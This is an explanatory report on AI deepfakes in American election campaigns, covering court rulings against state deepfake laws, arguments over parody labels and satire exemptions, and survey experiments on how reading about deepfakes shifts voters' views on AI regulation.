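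In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), a federal district judge in Hawaii permanently barred state officials from enforcing Act 191. The ruling came on 30 January, three days before the law was due to apply again. The state's lawyers had conceded that the law covered even a private message to one person. The judge also objected that speakers had to guess how risky a post was, and that officials would then assess the risk according to their own political views. Candidates would sue only over fakes that hurt them.

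Much of the case concerned whether Hawaii had a less restrictive option. The state's expert argued that deepfakes are too realistic and memorable, and spread too quickly, for corrections to work. The satirists' expert replied that written falsehoods have the same qualities. Barari, Lucas and Munger found something similar when they compared fake videos with text. Both experts thought that better media literacy would help. The state's expert objected mainly that improving it would take more resources than a ban, but the judge held that a state may not restrict speech to save effort.

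Hawaii agreed to settle in May 2026, according to *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Lawsuit Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii*, a statement from Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented the satirists. An appeal is therefore unlikely.

### The case against compulsory labels

A parody usually imitates its target closely, then lets the audience notice the exaggeration. A label that appears first gives the joke away. Requiring one also forces satirists to deliver a message they did not choose, which American courts are reluctant to allow even when the message is true.

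Supporters of this view also distrust the officials who would apply the rules. Newsom condemned a joke about a leading member of his own party and signed a law against such content less than two months later. He has since become the most prominent Democrat to use AI videos, many of them deepfakes that mock Trump, according to Reuters. Under AB 2839, anyone who received one of those deepfakes could have sued him, and a hostile official could have picked which jokes to pursue. Fighting even a weak case would have taken an amateur satirist time and money.

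The worry about officials is well founded, but the claim that labels ruin jokes is too broad. *Hustler* printed a disclaimer on its parody of Falwell, and Kohls put the word "PARODY" in his title, and neither seems to have thought this ruined the joke. However, they chose the wording and size themselves, and a small notice is very different from one that covers the screen.

### The case against a broad satire exemption

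Critics of the exemption say that "satire" has become a convenient label for fabricated quotations. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune that many people scrolling quickly mistake parody for the real thing, and that the makers of fake ads are too often happy when they do. Small print at the end of a video can serve as a legal defence even if few viewers are informed by it.

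One way to separate the two is to ask whether a video would still work if every viewer knew it was fake. The Talarico song would lose almost nothing, but Paxton's later ad would lose much of its force because it depends on viewers thinking they are hearing Talarico's own words. An exemption based on this question would protect the song and exclude the altered remarks, even if their maker sincerely called them satire. Cases such as the fake Schumer's confession would still be hard to decide.

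In the Pelosi and Buma experiment, fakes damaged politicians even though few viewers believed them. This finding gives the critics less support than it seems to, because political satire is meant to lower people's opinion of politicians. If that effect justified a restriction, it would also justify restricting cartoons.

The critics have a stronger case when they doubt that more speech will repair the harm. In the Falwell case, the Supreme Court observed that counterspeech cannot easily repair the damage a falsehood does to a reputation. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments also support this doubt, since a deepfake kept some of its influence despite a clear warning. Mendez relied on evidence that X's crowd-sourced notes and its chatbot, Grok, were already flagging misinformation at scale. Flagging a video does not necessarily undo its effect, but under strict scrutiny the state had to prove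 that the alternatives would fail.

### Clips that lose their context

A label can easily disappear when someone reposts a video. Kohls put one in the title of his Harris parody, but Musk's post left it out. People reshared the video more than 240,000 times, so asking each of them to add a notice would be impractical.

A small notice inside the picture would survive resharing but not cropping. Platforms could also attach a maker's own parody label to every copy they recognise. They are private companies, so doing this voluntarily would not raise the objection to government-compelled speech. It would have helped with the Harris video, because Kohls wanted viewers to know it was a parody, but it would not help when a maker hopes to be taken literally.

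Measuring how many viewers misread AI satire requires experiments, because the number cannot be estimated from the examples in the court records. Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment with the fake Barack Obama video comes close to testing what happens when satire loses its context, because its viewers never saw the comedian reveal the trick. However, it used a well-known clip and older technology.

Researchers could test the effect of labels directly by showing people an AI parody with no label, a small label throughout, or a label only at the end. They would then ask viewers whether the politician really said the words, whether the politician holds the view expressed, and how funny the video was. The second question matters because viewers can recognise the song as fake and still misunderstand Talarico's position. The third would test the claim that labels ruin jokes, which judges have so far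 accepted without measuring it.

### Narrower laws

Mendez suggested several laws that might survive. A state could prohibit false statements about when, where or how to vote, or false speech that actually intimidates voters or keeps them from voting. It could also let only candidates sue, and only over falsehoods that had harmed them.

The first kind of law might have covered the Biden robocalls, but it would not cover any of the ads about Talarico, Ossoff or Harris. The last kind could give Ossoff a claim over the quotation invented for him and Talarico a claim over his altered remarks. Each would still have to prove, probably long after the election, that the words harmed him. American law on attack ads may therefore end up close to where it was before AI, with defamation as the main remedy and the targeted candidate's reply as the only quick one.

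## Surveys on deepfakes and support for AI regulation

American courts have left campaigns considerable freedom to make deepfakes of their opponents, but voters would allow much less. Large majorities condemn the practice. In experiments, some people who had just read about it became more likely to want AI development halted, though they did not think much worse of the party responsible.

### Disapproval in 2024

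*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It reports three preregistered studies with more than 7,600 Americans, conducted between April and June 2024. For the first, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,199 people, using quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each person read short descriptions of nine campaign uses of AI, drawn at random from a list of fifteen, and rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each use worried them a lot and that it was not how campaigns should act.

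Deepfakes that attack an opponent worried 72% of respondents, and 68% saw them as violating campaign norms. The figures were almost identical for deepfakes that flatter a campaign's own candidate, so people seem to object to the fabrication itself as well as the harm to an opponent. AI-written social media posts from invented supporters worried 76%.

Many respondents also worried about routine uses of AI in campaigns. Using AI to write emails, speeches and policy documents worried 63%, only nine points fewer than attack deepfakes, and half were worried about AI that plans which doors volunteers should knock on. Some of this may come from the format, since people tend to agree with statements put to them in surveys, but much of the hostility to deepfakes is probably hostility to any use of AI in campaigns.

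### Support for halting AI

The second study was an experiment with 1,985 people from the online panel Prolific. One group read that candidates from all parties were using AI to make videos showing their opponents in fictional scenarios, such as making controversial statements. A second group read about AI that saves campaigns time, a third read about AI that tailors messages to voters, and a fourth read nothing.

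Everyone then answered the same questions. One question, modelled on a well-known public appeal, was whether they agreed that work on powerful AI systems, and their use, should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". Among those who had read about deepfakes, 38% agreed, compared with 29% of those who had read nothing.

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), an earlier version of the paper with full appendices, gives the other effects. The table compares people who read about deepfakes with people who read nothing. All changes except the one for the halt are in points on seven-point scales.

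| Attitude | Change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI in campaigns | +0.74 | 0.52 to 0.95 |
| Seeing AI use as a norm violation | +0.65 | 0.44 to 0.85 |
| Support for stricter rules on AI in campaigns | +0.61 | 0.39 to 0.82 |
| Feeling that AI reduces personal control | +0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Preference for safety over innovation | +0.23 | 0.02 to 0.43 |
| Support for stricter regulation of AI in general | +0.20 | −0.01 to 0.41 |
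| Support for a halt | +9 percentage points | 3 to 15 |

The halt result is one of the less secure findings, although it has attracted the most attention. The measure of support for regulating AI in general included the same demand for a halt, as well as strict government supervision and the view that societies are better off without powerful AI. People answered those items on a scale instead of with a yes or no, and the combined score did not clearly rise. Support for a halt was also only about six points higher among people who read about deepfakes than among those who read about AI saving campaigns time, a difference that could be due to chance.

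People who read about deepfakes mostly wanted to restrict deepfakes. Their support for rules on campaigns rose by about a third of a standard deviation, compared with about an eighth for regulation of AI in general.

### No clear penalty for the party

The text used in the second study attributed deepfake videos to all parties, so the study was a poor test of whether voters punish the party responsible. For the third study, Jungherr and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. They told a third of each group that Democratic candidates were making deepfake videos, told another third that Republican candidates were, and told the rest nothing.

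| Respondents | Party said to make deepfakes | Support for a halt (percentage points) | Rating of that party (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Democrats | +7 | −0.03 |
| Democrats | Republicans | +12 | −0.05 |
| Republicans | Republicans | 0 | +0.06 |
| Republicans | Democrats | +5 | −0.19 |
| Independents | Democrats | +3 | −0.09 |
| Independents | Republicans | +4 | +0.11 |

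Only three of these twelve changes are statistically significant: the two increases among Democrats in support for a halt, and the lower rating that Republicans gave Democrats. According to the paper's abstract, parties faced no significant drop with supporters, opponents or independents, but this overlooks the Republicans' lower rating of Democrats. The exception is minor, because chance produces about one significant result in every twenty tests and Republicans who think slightly less of Democrats were not going to vote for them anyway.

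Democrats who read about Democratic deepfakes and Republicans who read about Republican ones were both more likely than people who read nothing to call AI use a norm violation. But they liked their own party as much as before.

The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter. For every non-significant result, these ruled out changes larger than 0.216 standard deviations, or roughly 0.3 points on the rating scale. A smaller penalty among independents is still possible and might be worth avoiding in a close race.

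The effect on support for a halt was weaker this time. The six changes average about five points, compared with nine in the second study, and nearly all of the clear movement was among Democrats. The Republican results are harder to interpret. Republicans who read about their own party's deepfakes moved by 0.27 points on the scale from safety to innovation. The appendix describes this as a shift towards safety, but higher numbers on the scale are described as a stronger focus on innovation. If the sign is right, the text made these Republicans less cautious about AI.

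### Who gains and who pays

In the Pelosi and Buma experiment Petrova describes, deepfakes lowered viewers' opinions of the target even though few viewers believed them. If voters don't punish the party that made the fake, the campaign keeps any gain and has little electoral reason to hold back. The public directs its anger at AI as a whole, including its use by hospitals and software companies that have never made a political video.

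Economists would call the damage that campaign deepfakes do to AI's reputation an externality, a harm that falls largely on others, like factory smoke that neighbours breathe. A campaign that stopped using deepfakes would lose all the advantage they gave it but prevent only a tiny part of this damage, since other campaigns would keep using them.

Whether stricter regulation is a drawback depends on one's view of AI. Jungherr and colleagues worry that sweeping bans would slow harmless uses without reducing risk much. Someone who thinks governments regulate AI too lightly would see increased support for regulation as a benefit, though an accidental one.

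The argument also assumes that the penalty falls on the party, because that is what the experiment measured. The texts described unnamed "candidates", and participants did not rate them. A voter could lose respect for a senator over a video without changing their view of the senator's party. The experiment therefore leaves the size of the penalty for an individual candidate largely open.

Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) suggests that campaigns may lose support by using AI. In May 2026, the polling company asked 1,000 adults how they would react if they discovered that a campaign had used AI to write websites, advertising material and canvassing scripts. About 45% said they would be less likely to support the candidate, 11% said they would be more likely to, and 44% said it would make no difference.

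This does not necessarily contradict the experiment, because poll respondents were predicting their own behaviour towards an imaginary candidate with no party. Voters give up nothing by condemning such a candidate. A Republican who learns that the Republican candidate has used AI must weigh that against everything else at stake in the election, and the experiment suggests that party loyalty usually outweighs it. The poll was also about AI-written text, so it is weak evidence of how voters would punish a fabricated video.

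Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes research for the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a trade body. The research found that viewers trusted an ad's message less when it carried an AI disclaimer, even if the ad contained no AI. A campaign can avoid that loss of trust by leaving out a required disclaimer, unless somebody catches it, so disclaimer laws without active enforcement may reward less honest campaigns.

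FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) draws a different conclusion from the consultants' research, that AI attack ads may backfire by making voters doubt the accusation. That could happen, but voters can distrust an ad without sympathizing with its target. Wang and colleagues found that an AI label made people see an article as less accurate but hardly changed their support for the policy it discussed.

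### From mid-2024 to the midterms

Participants read a short description of deepfakes but did not watch any. Jungherr and colleagues think this may understate the effect of repeated, emotional videos and the coverage that follows them. The description also told participants that the videos were "pure fiction", whereas in real life someone taken in by a deepfake has no reason to be angry until they find out it is fake.

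Many people learn about political deepfakes by reading about them. The researchers classified 3,333 news articles about AI in American elections and found that 64% discussed deception, while only 9% discussed better campaign operations or voter outreach. The experiment may therefore be reasonably similar to reading one such article. However, the researchers measured attitudes immediately afterwards and did not check whether they lasted.

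The date is a bigger problem. In June 2024 most Americans had seen few AI campaign ads, and Republican participants were more likely than Democrats to support a halt (39% to 28% among those who read nothing). By May 2026 the parties' positions seemed to have reversed. In a Siena University and New York Times poll of registered voters that FiftyPlusOne cites, 42% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans called AI "mostly bad". The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is loose. But President Trump has embraced AI videos, and Republicans paid for most of the AI ads in the midterms, which could easily have changed how each party sees the technology.

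In 2024, Democrats reading about Republican deepfakes moved furthest towards supporting a halt. If that pattern still holds, the midterm ads would have produced the largest reaction of all and made AI regulation a more partisan issue. It is equally possible that two years of AI videos have made people harder to shock, or that nearly everyone likely to change their mind has already done so.

Later work by the same researchers has broadened the subject but has not settled this. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) ran an experiment in the United States and Britain on how people judge campaigns that contact voters through AI systems. It did not test deepfakes. Rauchfleisch, Jungherr and Wuttke (2025), in *Explaining public preferences for regulating Artificial Intelligence in election campaigns*, used surveys from the United States and Taiwan,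 but surveys taken at one moment can't show whether deepfakes caused the demand for rules. The most useful next step would be to repeat the 2024 experiment with today's voters, showing them a real ad instead of a description and asking them to rate a named candidate.

### Polls from the 2026 campaign

In an AAPC Foundation survey of 1,568 likely voters, 95% said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said (Greenwood, 2026, *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*). If the video carried a notice disclosing the use of AI, 93% still called it unacceptable.

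Respondents were nearly as strict about a campaign cloning its own candidate's voice, which 84% found unacceptable without disclosure and 80% with it. Opinion was divided only on using AI in fundraising emails and texts, which 51% objected to without disclosure and 46% with it. These results are more credible because the poll's sponsor represents professionals who make campaign ads and might have preferred to find greater acceptance of AI.

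Most states have chosen disclaimer laws, which let a campaign attribute invented words to an opponent as long as it says they are invented. Yet 93% of likely voters consider this unacceptable. Many people who disapprove of a lie in a campaign would still not want a judge to ban it, and the poll can't show how many.

In a Verasight survey, 74% of respondents said that campaigns should always have to disclose their use of AI to write, edit or generate messages. Another 10% wanted disclosure only for images, video or audio, and 8% only for misleading content. Only 3.5% said that campaigns should not have to disclose it. Most respondents therefore wanted disclosure even for minor uses, such as spell-checking a leaflet, as well as for deepfakes. Support might have been lower if the question had mentioned how common such notices would become.

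A Marist University survey of 2–4 March 2026 found that 85% of Americans expected AI-made political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, FiftyPlusOne reports. Someone who expected a few false videos to circulate and change nothing could also say yes, so the 85% doesn't measure fear that AI will decide elections.

Fewer people say that AI has deceived them. In a Scripps News and Talker Research poll published on 14 October, 43% of voters said they had been fooled by AI ads this campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). A version of the article from about an hour earlier gave the figure as 40% (Rafferty, 2026, *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*), so 43% appears to be the corrected figure.

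Even 43% is surprisingly high, given that AI ads made up less than 2% of campaign advertising. Some respondents may have been thinking of unpaid posts, and, as in the Hungarian survey, people can't always tell which content was made with AI. The figure is better evidence of how unsure voters feel than of how many voters the ads deceived.

In an October 2024 Morning Consult poll of 2,001 registered voters, most said they had already come across AI misinformation, according to ARI's *Polling Shows Most Voters Say They’ve Been Exposed to AI Misinformation*. ARI, a group that advocates AI regulation, commissioned the poll. Political campaigns spent almost nothing on AI-made ads in that election cycle, so what people say they have seen evidently depends on news coverage and social media as well as on ads.

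AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), based on interviews with 1,036 adults in July and August, found that only 20% thought it was easy to check whether AI-generated information was accurate. About 22% thought AI would make it easier to know which information about the government was true, while 46% expected it to make complicated subjects easier to understand.

Support for regulating AI in general is also strong. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate it. The proposal is attractive partly because it leaves open what the agency would forbid, so a voter worried about deepfakes and one worried about losing their job could both support it.

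### How much of the demand comes from deepfakes

The 2024 experiment offers a rough way to estimate the contribution of deepfakes. In the group that had just read about them, 38% wanted a halt, but 29% did so in the group that had read nothing. The text therefore accounts for nine of the 38 points, or about a quarter:

share due to the text = (38 − 29) ÷ 38 ≈ 24%

The estimate of a quarter applies only to the halt, so it is not the share of all demand for regulation that comes from deepfakes. It could be too low, because people who read nothing in the experiment had often read about deepfakes elsewhere, and some of the 29% may be due to that. It could also be too high, because few people answer a pollster moments after reading about deepfakes, and the third study found a smaller effect. Three-quarters of voters now want an AI regulator, and nobody has measured how many of them would change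 their minds if political deepfakes disappeared.

The first study compared deepfakes indirectly with some other worries. Its participants answered questions about campaigns and, in the same survey, rated three broader statements about AI's risks on a seven-point scale.

| Statement | Average agreement (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes that attack opponents worry me a lot | 5.45 |
| Unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence | 5.47 |
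| Military AI can lead to unintended escalation | 5.24 |
| AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment | 5.12 |

On this evidence, people find deepfakes about as troubling as catastrophe and somewhat more troubling than job losses. But people agree more readily that something "could" happen than that it is "likely", and agreeing with either doesn't mean they are worried. The list also left out data centres and children's safety. People can agree strongly with all four statements and still care about only one when they vote.

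Much of the worry about deepfakes seems to come from a wider worry about AI, and not only the other way round. For each extra point of agreement with the broader risk statements, participants' worry about AI in campaigns was about half a point higher. The American and Taiwanese surveys fit this too. The University of Bamberg's *Neuer Artikel*, which summarises them, reports that general attitudes to AI and psychological dispositions help predict who wants rules for elections. Somebody who fears for their job or distrusts technology companies may see a deepfake as one more reason to dislike AI.

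Gallup found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents also disapproved of AI-made people and voices in commercial advertising, so dislike of them is not limited to politics. Economic resentment may be another reason people want regulation. In Verasight's poll, 63% agreed that AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations, and banning political deepfakes would not address that complaint.

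Deepfakes therefore probably add to the demand for AI regulation without being its main source. The evidence is indirect, because none of these questions made people choose between concerns about deepfakes, jobs, electricity-hungry data centres, children's safety and catastrophe. Asking people to rank these concerns would help, but people are not always good at explaining their own opinions. Extending the 2024 experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give each group a short text on a different subject, then compare how much each text raised support for the same regulation.

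### Whether public anger moved lawmakers

Many states passed laws on AI in political content before voters had seen much to object to. Nineteen states had such laws by October 2024, according to ARI. By May 2026 there were 28, most of which required disclosure rather than banning anything, The Express Tribune (2026) reports. About two-thirds of the states with a law in May 2026 had therefore adopted one by the end of the 2024 campaign, in which paid AI ads were almost absent.

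In the April 2024 survey, 68% of respondents already saw attack deepfakes as a norm violation, so legislators could expect a disclosure law to be popular. But they must have been responding mostly to warnings, a few famous incidents and their own fears of becoming targets. California's legislature, for example, was responding to the Harris parody.

Organised groups also campaigned. Ilana Beller leads state legislative work on AI at Public Citizen, a liberal consumer group. Such a group can make it easier for a state to act by supplying arguments and examples from elsewhere. To show that its campaigning changed the outcome, one would have to compare states where it campaigned with similar states where it didn't.

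Public opinion also does little to explain why some states acted and others did not. If 95% of likely voters nationwide reject fabricated videos, the figure can't be low in many states. Yet a disclosure bill stalled in Texas, and Congress has passed no rule on AI in political ads. The difference must have another cause, such as which party controls a chamber or how much its members benefit from AI ads.

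Scandals with identifiable victims have sometimes produced faster action. Several governments acted against Grok within weeks, and the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act during the same scandal. But the House had not voted on the bill by mid-November, despite Paris Hilton's lobbying.

Jungherr and colleagues became more cautious about the political effects of their findings. The 2025 version warns that public pressure could lead to overly restrictive rules. The published version adds a comparison with gun control, on which the United States has not acted despite strong and lasting public concern, and describes the shift in opinion as symbolic pressure on policymakers.

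Public support may put even less pressure on legislators over AI than over gun control, because many voters know where their representative stands on guns. In Verasight's survey, 78% of respondents felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI. A legislator has less reason to fear voters who want a law but don't expect to get one, particularly if they will vote for the same party either way.
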